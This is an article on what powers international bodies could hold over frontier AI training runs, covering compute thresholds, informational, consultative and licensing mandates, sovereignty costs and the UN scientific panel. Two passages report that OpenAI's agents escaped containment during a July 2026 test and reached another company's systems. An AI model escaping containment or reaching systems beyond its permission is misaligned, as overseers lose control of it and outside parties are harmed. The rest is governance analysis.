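# Mandates of international bodies that evaluate or license frontier AI training runs

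## What it means to give an international body power over AI training

Companies build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier models, through very large computations called training runs. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and heads of government have proposed giving an international body a role in overseeing these runs. Some proposals would have the body collect and publish facts, others would let it review and comment on a run in advance, and a few would require a company to get its permission before starting. A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states give it in its founding text or in later decisions. As of early December 2026, no international body had a mandate to license or forbid training runs, so most of the evidence about how such mandates work in practice comes from other fields, such as nuclear energy, aviation and finance.

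### Training runs and their size

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data or substantially extends an existing one. A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. In the first stage, called pre-training, the computer uses the current numbers to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of text, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet very useful as an assistant.

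After pre-training, a model goes through post-training. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a person or an automatic checker scores the attempt. The computer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can repeat post-training on an existing model many times, which makes it hard to decide what a rule should cover. A rule that counts only pre-training misses later rounds that may add dangerous abilities, while a rule that counts every adjustment covers thousands of minor projects.

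Private companies carry out most frontier training, in data centres where tens of thousands of specialised chips run together for weeks or months. The United Nations University working paper *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) described safety expertise and computing resources as highly concentrated in a few companies, mostly in the United States. According to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN's AI Advisory Body, none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. The advisers did, however, know of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run. Most members of a worldwide body would therefore have few or no frontier training runs of their own to regulate.

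The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One such operation, for instance the multiplication of two numbers, is one FLOP. For the pre-training of a language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the total in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. A run with a trillion parameters ($10^{12}$) and ten trillion tokens ($10^{13}$) needs about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. An outsider who knows nothing about the model can estimate nearly the same figure from the hardware. Twenty thousand chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

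This second route explains much of the appeal of basing international rules on computation. The chips, electricity and time used in training leave traces outside the developer's records, and a regulator can estimate the total computation before the run begins, when there is no model to test.

A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, is only a proxy for a model's ability. Hausenloy and Dennis noted that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is "frontier", and that the link between computation and ability could weaken as algorithms improve. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost about $1 million to reproduce four years later.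 Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations (FLOP) needed, but the rest comes from better algorithms, which reduce it. Models of a given ability can therefore come to fall below the threshold unless it is regularly revised.

### International bodies and the states behind them

"International organisation" is a loose term. Maas and Villalobos's literature review *International AI Institutions* (2023) applies it to formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, to small secretariats that help states carry out a particular treaty, and to informal groups such as the G7. A body with legal power over AI training would most likely be a formal organisation, because the G7 has no treaty through which it could bind its members.

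A treaty gives a body its mandate in steps. Governments negotiate a text that sets out the body's organs, tasks and powers. They sign it, which usually signals an intention to join, and then ratify it, which commits them legally. The treaty takes effect once enough of them have ratified it. For example, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in 2024, but according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark global AI treaty*, it enters into force three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council. Once a treaty is in force, the body can do little beyond what the text allows. If the text has no clause on inspection, the body cannot send inspectors into a data centre against the state's wishes, even if the training run is worrying.

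The newest example in AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine states, including China, Russia and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, lists the organization's aims as international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The report mentions no power over training runs.

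Treaties normally bind only the states that join them, not companies. A treaty rule requiring advance notice of every training run above some size has no effect on a developer until the state where the developer operates puts the rule into its own law, names a regulator and punishes violations. A company can therefore avoid the rule by training in a state that never joined, or in one that joined but did little to implement it. The Council of Europe convention leaves states plenty of room to do little. According to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, it covers the public sector and companies acting on its behalf, lets each state decide how far other companies must comply, and exempts activities that protect national security. The European Union is the main exception, since its regulations, including the AI Act, bind companies directly, though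 the AI Act does not require a licence to train.

### Three powers over one run

Suppose the company wants to carry out the imagined run of $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in one of the body's member states.

With an informational power, the body can obtain, produce or publish information about the run but cannot decide whether it proceeds. The state's law requires the company to report the planned FLOP, the site, the start date and, later, its safety test results. The state passes the report to the body, which checks it and publishes a summary. Even if the summary is alarming, the run continues as planned unless someone else, such as a government, an investor or a rival state, decides to act on it.

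A consultative power adds a duty to consult the body before a training run. The state must notify the body, say 60 days before the start, and the body's experts give an opinion. They might advise that the company wait until it can protect the finished weights against theft. The government must consider the opinion, and a careful treaty would make it reply in writing, but it may then reject the advice and let the run begin. Some designs add a standstill, a fixed period in which a run may not start or continue while others examine it. The delay matters a lot to a company in a race, but the state still decides what happens when the period ends. The state breaks the treaty if it fails to notify the body or observe the standstill, but not if it rejects the advice.

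A decisional power gives the body, instead of the state, the final decision on a training run. The body may be able to order the state to halt the run. Or the treaty may make the run unlawful without a licence, which the body grants in advance and can revoke. If the body refuses a licence, the state must use its own courts and police to stop the company, and a state that knowingly lets the run go ahead breaches the treaty.

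A licence requirement and a power to order a halt have opposite effects when the body does not act. A deadlocked board or overworked staff blocks the run if it needs a licence, but lets it proceed if the body's only power is to order a halt. Anyone reading a draft mandate can learn a good deal by checking what happens to a run if the body objects and if it never responds.

Words like "evaluate", "audit" and "oversee" leave both questions open. Suppose the body's testers find, partway through a training run, that the model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. The body's power depends on what follows from that result, even though the testers might run the same tests on the same model in every case. If the body may only publish the result, its power is informational. If it sends the result to the government with a recommendation that the government must consider, its power is consultative.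 If the treaty says that training must stop after such a result, the testers have in effect made a decision that binds a state.

Evaluation and licensing are often not clearly distinguished in the literature. Ho and colleagues, for example, define the single function "monitor compliance" as carrying out audits or evaluations and issuing certifications or licences, although accepting the first is very different for a state from accepting the second.

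A body with more power over training also needs better tests. Hausenloy and Dennis observed that licensing, auditing and standards all depend on evaluations, and called the techniques of 2023 primitive because testers prompt a model to see what it will do and can miss abilities that appear only later. Their example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that outsiders adapted to produce music months after its release. Testing has improved since, but a test that finds no dangerous ability still doesn't prove that there is none. A body that only publishes its findings can include that warning, but a licensing body has to approve or refuse, and may mistakenly give official approval to a dangerous model. It also can't test a new model before the training run starts, so it has to base a licence to begin on indirect evidence: the planned FLOP, the developer's security and the behaviour of the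 developer's earlier models.

### How the idea developed

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), one of the early prominent proposals, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of the AI developer OpenAI argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. The AI version would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computation. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set security levels. Companies would start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Models well below the threshold would not face "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits".

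OpenAI's list of powers does not include licensing training runs. But OpenAI also floated a worldwide agreement, backed by a new organisation, to cap the yearly growth of frontier AI capability. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce such a cap without deciding which runs may go ahead. The nuclear comparison supports international licensing less than it seems to, because the IAEA inspects and reports, while national regulators license reactors.

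Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, identified eight functions for international bodies and grouped them into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would give researchers the computing power and models they need. The commission's power would be informational, and the last two bodies would mainly do their own work. Nearly all the contentious powers would belong to the governance organisation, and much depends on whether it would monitor compliance. The group expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly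 difficult, though they thought great powers might share an interest in safety.

By the time Maas and Villalobos surveyed the field they could count 49 proposals for new AI institutions, which they sorted into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
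- international joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

Only the enforcement model clearly implies decision-making power. The review also cautions that states have come to prefer extending existing norms and institutions to creating new ones, and that the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements instead of treaties.

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI considered whether to propose a new international agency, an option included in its terms of reference. Its members served in a personal capacity and described their 2024 report as a majority consensus. They concluded that nobody had yet made a convincing case for an agency that could demand reports, check compliance and enforce rules, and that member states were reluctant to pay for a costly new body. They recommended lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small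 AI office in the UN Secretariat. Hausenloy and Dennis had reached a similar view a year earlier because they thought the UN lacked the technical capacity to regulate and was better at building norms.

The advisers wrote that a stronger institution might become necessary if risks grew more serious and more concentrated. The possible triggers they named were the prospect of uncontrollable systems, systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. They also conceded that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late. Their list of functions for such an agency includes setting standards, monitoring dangerous systems, investigating incidents and verifying compliance, but not granting permission to train.

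### The position in December 2026

Events have since moved closer to the first of those triggers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reported that the UN's new scientific panel called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control.

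Governments have responded with requests and voluntary pledges. In September more than 20 leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution, but their statement created no agency and was not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, within a year (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). His request suggests that no existing body has the power to stop a training run. Two days later a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee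 approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A licensing treaty is probably a long way off, since members are this divided over a text about discussion.

Both states and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a declaration led by France the same month. They promised to share information and give early warning of serious incidents, but the declaration is also non-binding, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The White House accord with six technology companies is a national arrangement, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported that it is voluntary. The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

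None of these arrangements gives an international body the power to make decisions about a training run. National governments still write and enforce whatever binding rules exist, while the UN provides a forum for discussion. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

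## How to tell what a state gives up

A government considering a treaty on AI training will want to know how much control over its own decisions it would lose, which political scientists call the sovereignty cost. A body's type of power (informational, consultative or decisional) indicates this cost only roughly. A licensing body that can refuse a run by simple majority takes far more control from a state than one that needs a unanimous vote to refuse. A body that only publishes reports can still hurt a country whose chip suppliers act on them.

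### Consent and the limits of a mandate

No world parliament can impose a training rule on an unwilling state. Most international norms come from the direct consent or practice of states, as Abbott, Keohane and colleagues note in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). Once a state consents, it can't drop the commitment just because its preferences change. It must carry out the treaty in good faith even where its own law conflicts, and it is legally responsible for a breach even if no official intended it. An injured state can claim restitution or compensation. Because such claims often fail in practice, international law also lets the injured state retaliate proportionately.

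States' consent also limits what the body can do. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) treats delegation as a grant of authority from states, and a body that goes beyond the grant acts without legal power, or *ultra vires*. States and bodies often disagree about where the grant ends. In 1994 the committee that monitors the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights claimed it could judge whether states' reservations to the treaty were valid, and several states, including the United States, objected. An AI body with authority over "training runs" could easily start a similar dispute by deciding that the term covers a long round of reinforcement learning on an old model.

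Some governments go further and argue that they cannot sign away a sovereign right. The classic answer comes from the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). In March 1921 German officials refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal because it carried 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for a Polish naval base, and Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia. But the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued. Germany replied that its rights as a neutral were an essential part of its sovereignty and that it could not have renounced them in advance.

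The judges rejected this. They accepted that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". They added that a court should interpret an unclear limit on sovereignty narrowly, but not so narrowly that it denies what the text plainly grants. Schücking (1923), the German judge, dissented and argued that a right of this kind over a state's territory should limit that state's sovereignty as little as possible. A state that signs a plainly worded ban on unlicensed training therefore can't expect a court to release it later, though it might have a chance if the wording is vague.

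*Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty* criticizes the judgment, arguing that the judges avoided the conflict between international rules and sovereignty by calling treaty-making an attribute of sovereignty. Germany had also accepted the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power, so its legal consent is weak evidence that it was free to choose. Even if a state keeps its sovereignty in law, it may have lost much of its practical control. Bradley and Kelley therefore find the term "sovereignty cost" misleading and prefer to talk about reduced autonomy.

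### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues assess an international arrangement by how far it legally binds states (obligation), how clearly it defines what they must do (precision), and how much authority it gives third parties to interpret, apply or add to the rules (delegation). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise, but its parties said explicitly that it wasn't legally binding. In an AI treaty, states could likewise make a binding promise not to train above some number of FLOP but create no body to check compliance, or they could write detailed safety rules that aren't legally binding.

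Drafters can also soften a binding obligation. The UN climate convention requires action only after a state has considered its own priorities and circumstances, and the European human rights convention allows exceptions in a public emergency. The obvious equivalent for AI is an exemption for national security. If each government decides for itself which runs qualify, it may give up very little even under a strict licensing rule.

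A vague rule leaves states free if they interpret it themselves, but gives an international body more power if the body interprets it. This is why the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime when governments negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998. A board that may stop any run with "unacceptable risks" has far more discretion than one that may stop only runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP whose developer has failed a listed security test. However, a developer can avoid the more precise rule by stopping at $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

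### What makes delegation costly

Bradley and Kelley go further into delegation and distinguish eight types of authority:

- legislative: to create or amend treaties, or issue binding directives
- adjudicative: to decide disputes
- regulatory: to write detailed rules that fill gaps in a treaty
- monitoring and enforcement
- agenda-setting: to decide what states or other bodies must consider
- research and advice
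- policy implementation: to spend money and run programmes
- redelegation: to pass authority on to someone else

A body that collects reports on training runs needs only research and monitoring authority. If it can lower the compute threshold without asking states to ratify the change, it also has regulatory authority. If it hires private testers, it redelegates some of its authority. A training licence best fits the legislative category, which in this classification includes the power to make otherwise unlawful conduct lawful. The example given is the UN Security Council, which can authorise military force that the UN Charter would otherwise prohibit.

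States that delegate to an international body lose control over decisions, compromise on policy, face penalties or a damaged reputation if they break their promises, and spend money and staff time. They give up more when the body's acts have greater legal effect, which depends on whether the acts are binding and whether anyone can enforce them. They also give up more when the body is more independent. A body is more independent if its mandate is vague, states oversee it loosely, it can act without their agreement, it has its own money, and members find it hard to leave. States can withhold even compulsory contributions. In the 1990s the United States refused to pay its UN dues until the organisation reformed. An AI body that relied on yearly payments from the United States and China would probably hesitate to refuse a training run in either country.

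How much a state gives up also depends on the subject matter. It gives up a great deal when it delegates authority over security or over matters that states have traditionally regulated themselves, and less in areas such as international waters and outer space. Frontier training belongs with the first group, because it takes place on a state's own territory and produces models with military uses.

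The same treaty can also require one member to give up far more than another. Bradley and Kelley compare the Dominican Republic with Iran. Both accept limits on nuclear weapons by delegating to the IAEA, but only Iran gives up something it might otherwise have done. Most members of a worldwide AI body would be like the Dominican Republic, because they have few or no frontier training runs to give up. What a state gives up also depends on its influence within the body. The United States, for instance, has much more control over the World Bank than most members do.

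A state that gives up little when it signs a treaty can end up giving up more later. In the late 1960s the United States agreed that the International Court of Justice could settle disputes under a treaty on consular relations, which mostly concerned matters such as the immunity of consuls. From the late 1990s the court used a clause about notice to arrested foreigners to rule on American death-penalty cases, and in 2005 the United States withdrew from the agreement that gave the court this role. A fixed compute threshold could cause a similar surprise. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford training runs that cross it, so the rule comes to cover a whole industry instead of a handful of runs.

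A state can also lose control to other states instead of to officials. This happens through pooling, in which states decide jointly under a rule that lets a majority bind a minority. In the International Monetary Fund, for example, some amendments take effect over a member's objection if members with 85% of the votes agree. Bradley and Kelley count pooling as a form of delegation, but *Measuring International Authority*, by Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and their co-authors, scores the two separately.

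Scoring the secretariat's powers separately from the board's voting rules makes sense for AI because a government may trust expert staff but not a board where its rivals have votes, or the reverse. A veto lets a government protect its own training runs if the board must be unanimous to refuse a licence, but if the board must be unanimous to grant one, any member can block another's runs.

### Six questions about one training run

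For a draft mandate on AI, six practical questions cover most of this, and the table below applies them to the imagined run of $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The reporting and consultation duties work as in the earlier example, with consultation requiring a 60-day standstill and a written reply. Under the licence, a board of member states must approve the run by a two-thirds vote. All three treaties let a state leave on twelve months' notice.

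| Question | Reporting duty | Consultation duty | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the body's act binding? | No. The state must report, but the summary binds nobody. | No. The state must notify and wait, but may reject the opinion. | Yes. Without approval the run is unlawful. |
| Can the state refuse or opt out? | It can ignore the summary. | It can reject the advice if it replies. | No, unless the treaty has an exemption. |
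| Who votes? | Nobody votes on the run. | Experts agree an opinion, and the government decides. | Member states, including rivals. |
| Can the body act on its own initiative? | Staff can ask questions and choose what to publish. | Experts can ask for more facts but cannot extend the wait. | The board can revoke a licence during training. |
| Does it reach companies directly? | No. The state collects the reports. | No. The state makes the company wait. | Partly. The company needs the body's approval, but the state enforces the rule. |
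| How fast can the state leave? | Twelve months, though it has little reason to. | Twelve months, much longer than the wait. | Twelve months, during which a refusal still applies. |
| Longest lawful delay to the run | None | 60 days | About twelve months, if the state gives notice at once |
| Cost to a state with frontier developers | Low | Moderate | High |
| Cost to a state without them | Very low | Very low | Low for now |

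The delays and the answers to the six questions follow from the assumed treaty terms. The ratings in the last two rows are the author's own judgements, not scores from any of the scholars above.

Consultation is rated "moderate", even though the state keeps the final decision, because a 60-day wait makes a project with about 90 days of training two-thirds longer unless the company gives notice while it is still preparing. With early notice, the state gives up little more than it would under a reporting duty. The "low" rating for a licence in a state without frontier developers could also change if that state later wants to train a large model, because it would then need other members' votes.

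Small changes to a mandate's text could change how much a state gives up. A state gives up much more under a reporting duty if the body may demand the model weights or enter a military data centre. It gives up little under a licensing requirement if the body must grant a licence to any developer that meets a published checklist, because the board then has hardly any discretion.

### When a non-binding finding costs more

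The table covers formal powers, which can be a misleading guide to what a state gives up. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body, issues non-binding food standards, but a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement treats them as the presumptive rule. A WTO member that wants stricter regulation must show a scientific need for it, and the European Union lost a dispute over hormones in beef on this point, as Bradley and Kelley describe. Rulings of the International Court of Justice bind the states in a case, but the Security Council had never enforced one when Bradley and Kelley wrote in 2008, and national courts do not usually treat the rulings as directly enforceable.

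A non-binding finding about AI could work like a Codex standard if someone with leverage acted on it. Suppose a body reports that a country's developers can't protect their model weights from theft. If chip exporters then stop deliveries or foreign customers leave, the country loses more than it would from a binding order it could ignore. International blacklists of countries with weak controls on money laundering put pressure on governments in much the same way.

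Publicity alone is a weaker form of pressure. In May 2006 the UN Committee Against Torture called on the United States to close its prison at Guantanamo Bay. The call drew wide attention, but the prison stayed open. So anyone using the six questions should also ask who would act on a finding and what they could withhold from the state. A country that makes its own chips and sells its models mostly at home would have less to fear from a bad report than one that imports its chips.

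Legal obligation still matters. Bradley and Kelley point out that breaking an international obligation may have worse consequences for a state with strong domestic mechanisms for implementing it. If one country's courts and regulators would stop an unlicensed run and its rival's would quietly allow it, the same licence rule restricts the first country much more. This imbalance is a reasonable objection to an agreement between rivals, and voting rules don't remove it.

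### What a state gets in return

A government that keeps full control of its own training runs has no say over anyone else's. That independence offers limited protection if a foreign model can carry out cyberattacks across borders or thieves can copy its weights. Bradley and Kelley note that delegating authority to an international body can strengthen a state's control over what crosses its borders, and that promises are more credible when such a body can monitor them. A licensing treaty would give a member a vote on its rivals' runs in exchange for their votes on its own.

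Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the rival complies. Let $L$ be what a state loses by restricting its own training, $G$ what it gains if the rival is equally restrained, $D$ the further harm if the rival cheats and gets ahead, and $p$ the probability that the rival complies. The treaty benefits the state if

$$pG - L - (1-p)D > 0$$

With made-up values of $G = 2L$ and $D = L$, this requires $p$ to be above two-thirds. If cheating does no further harm ($D = 0$), $p$ only needs to be above one-half. Better inspection raises $p$, so it can make a state willing to accept a mandate that requires it to give up more.

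Research on delegation in other fields is mixed on whether rivals would agree to delegate. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* presents a formal model in which states delegate only if their preferences are fairly similar and they are not very uncertain about each other's. States in the model misrepresent their preferences to pull common policy towards the outcome they want, and delegation gives them more incentive to do so. By that standard, competing AI powers are poor candidates for delegation.

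In *When, What, and Why Do States Choose to Delegate?*, Koremenos (2008) studied a large set of treaties registered with the UN and found that almost half delegate some function. Delegation to outside bodies was more common where states faced enforcement problems or uncertainty, and where the parties were numerous and varied. Her data cover only agreements that states reached, so they can't show how often rivals gave up before signing. States most often delegated dispute resolution, which is very different from the power to license training runs. Her findings are therefore much more encouraging for a body that settles disputes over whether a run was reported correctly than for a licensing board.

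### An early application to AI

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) applies the idea of sovereignty costs to a proposed International Artificial Intelligence Organization. It covers AI regulation in general, not training runs. The paper compares "hard" arrangements, with binding rules and strong institutions, to "soft" ones built on recommendations and informal cooperation. Hard arrangements make promises more credible, but they take more autonomy from states and adapt slowly. Soft ones are quicker to agree on and easier to change, but they put less pressure on states to comply.

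Some features of AI favoured a strong regulator. Violations would be hard to detect, and the prospect of an advantage over other countries would tempt states to cheat. They thought that powerful collective oversight and enforcement would probably be indispensable in the long run. But AI also affects national security, and states are reluctant to delegate decisions or share information in that area. Nobody could yet predict which problems would matter most, either. They concluded that consensus on a strong regulator was "off the table" for the time being. They proposed that the organisation begin informally in a neutral country, issue non-binding guidelines and standards, and bring governments together before their national policies diverged.

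This is a sensible reading of what states will accept, but if cheating is tempting and hard to detect, a voluntary system is weakest against the developers and governments that most need restraint. Erdélyi and Goldsmith answer that states can learn under soft rules and adopt harder ones later.

International rules have become more binding over time in some fields but not in others. Abbott and colleagues describe how a loosely worded 1985 convention on the ozone layer led within two years to the precise and binding Montreal Protocol. The legal strength of the rules on whaling stayed roughly constant, and that of the rules on exchange rates seems to have declined. Erdélyi and Goldsmith claim only that soft law sometimes leads to hard law, and they leave open whether states would want that for AI.

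## Powers to collect and publish information

Under the lightest mandate, an international body only gathers facts about AI training and publishes some of them. The treaty's drafters must still decide what a company or state must report, who receives the report, whether anyone may check it, and how much of it the public can see.

The answers depend on what the information is for. A scientific assessment summarizes what researchers already know. The body learns from advance notice that a large run is coming, and from an incident report that something has gone wrong. A public register lets anyone look up the runs or incidents that states have declared. The first row of the table describes roughly what the UN's new scientific panel does. The other rows show one possible design for a run like the imagined one of $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

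| Function | Contents | Who tells whom | Possible check | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Published research on abilities and risks | Researchers publish, and a panel reads | Experts compare studies | An annual report |
| Advance notice | Developer, site, start date, planned FLOP | Company to state, state to body | Staff compare the FLOP with the site's chips | The number of runs and their rough size |
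| Incident report | What the system did, the harm, the repair | Company to state, state to body, within days | Staff compare it with the victim's account | A summary, after the repair |
| Public register | Model, FLOP used, safety tests and results | State to body, after the run | Outsiders look for errors | Nearly the whole entry |

The body can check some declarations without inspectors. Suppose the company declares only $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for 90 days on the twenty thousand chips in the earlier example. At full speed, the chips could perform about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations in that time, so the declared run would use about 13% of their capacity instead of the 40% assumed earlier. The body's staff can ask why. The company may have an innocent reason, such as renting two-thirds of the chips to customers. But if it won't explain, a body with only informational powers can only publish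 its doubts.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly set out the panel's mandate in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. This was possible partly because the resolution imposes few obligations.

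The panel's task is to synthesise and analyse "existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It issues one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add briefs on particular themes. Its co-chairs also answer questions in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution doesn't require states or companies to supply data, and it gives the panel no power to examine models or investigate incidents. General Assembly resolutions of this kind also don't legally bind states. When the panel called the escape of OpenAI's agents in July a warning about losing control, it could not have compelled OpenAI to hand over its logs.

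The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so the panel would have no authority to assess a model trained by a defence ministry, even one trained on the same chips and with the same methods as a commercial developer's.

To protect the panel's independence, the Assembly requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation. The UN Secretariat must support the panel "within existing resources". States, foundations and private companies may also make voluntary contributions, so AI developers could help pay for assessments of their own products. The UN must make voluntary contributions public.

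The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days a year where governments and others discuss the panel's report and share experience. Each meeting has its own two co-chairs, who write a summary. The co-chairs of the second meeting, in 2027, must also hold consultations so that governments can agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. The Dialogue has no power to adopt rules.

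Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Tony Oweke, who helped to secure both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that members can review them together, and perhaps give them "more teeth", only in 2027 or 2028. Other UN officials expect little more than discussion before then. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunication agency, considers binding global rules essentially unachievable in the present political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

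### What the panel reported

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than a week before the Dialogue, and plans a fuller one for 2027. Its central finding is that governments need evidence before they can regulate AI sensibly, but conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel faces the same problem because it can only review existing research, and the model that researchers tested may be out of date by the time the panel weighs their study.

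The panel also found that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Even a plain summary of the evidence is useful to their governments, since many could not produce one themselves. More than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist, but hardly anyone tests whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

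Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* recounts that the panel, in a statement about the report, called for stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards. That is close to a recommendation, and a strict reader of "non-prescriptive" might object. But the panel spoke of needs in general, which is much easier to defend than a finding that a named company should delay a specific training run.

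### Who edits the summary

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and has a narrower subject and a looser legal basis. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it and now also co-chairs the UN panel. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

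*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) examined how the interim version was produced. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record a dissent, but Bengio had full editorial control. The Irish representative dissented, complaining that the tone was "excessively negative". The countries involved were few and mostly rich, and the interim version covered only the risks of advanced general-purpose AI, though many governments care as much about the benefits. Its writers relied on published sources and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data. The UN panel has a much wider membership and scope but no right to company data either.

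Governments can have a far larger role in writing such a report. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists write the long assessment, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments can hardly dismiss wording that their own delegations approved. According to Pouget and colleagues, the process wins strong political support, which helps findings pass directly into national and international policy.

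The IPCC's process is slow and may make its reports less candid. A full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. For AI, the delay alone would be a severe problem. At the rate that Ho and colleagues cited, the computing cost of a given level of performance would fall a thousandfold in six years, about the length of one IPCC cycle.

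Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted two reports: a slow, broad one that UN members would help write, and a fast, narrow one by independent scientists. The General Assembly only partly followed this plan. It gave the UN panel a broad subject but an annual deadline, and the resolution doesn't require governments to approve the text. This protects the panel's findings from changes by diplomats, but it also leaves governments freer to ignore findings they haven't approved.

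### Incident reports between the United States and China

Reports of an AI system breaking into foreign computers need to be shared within hours, whereas a scientific panel can wait for publications. The two countries with 90% of the large-scale computing power have agreed to notify each other of such events directly, without an international body.

At President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for incidents. The two governments' texts, printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,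 pointed out that it was unclear what would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

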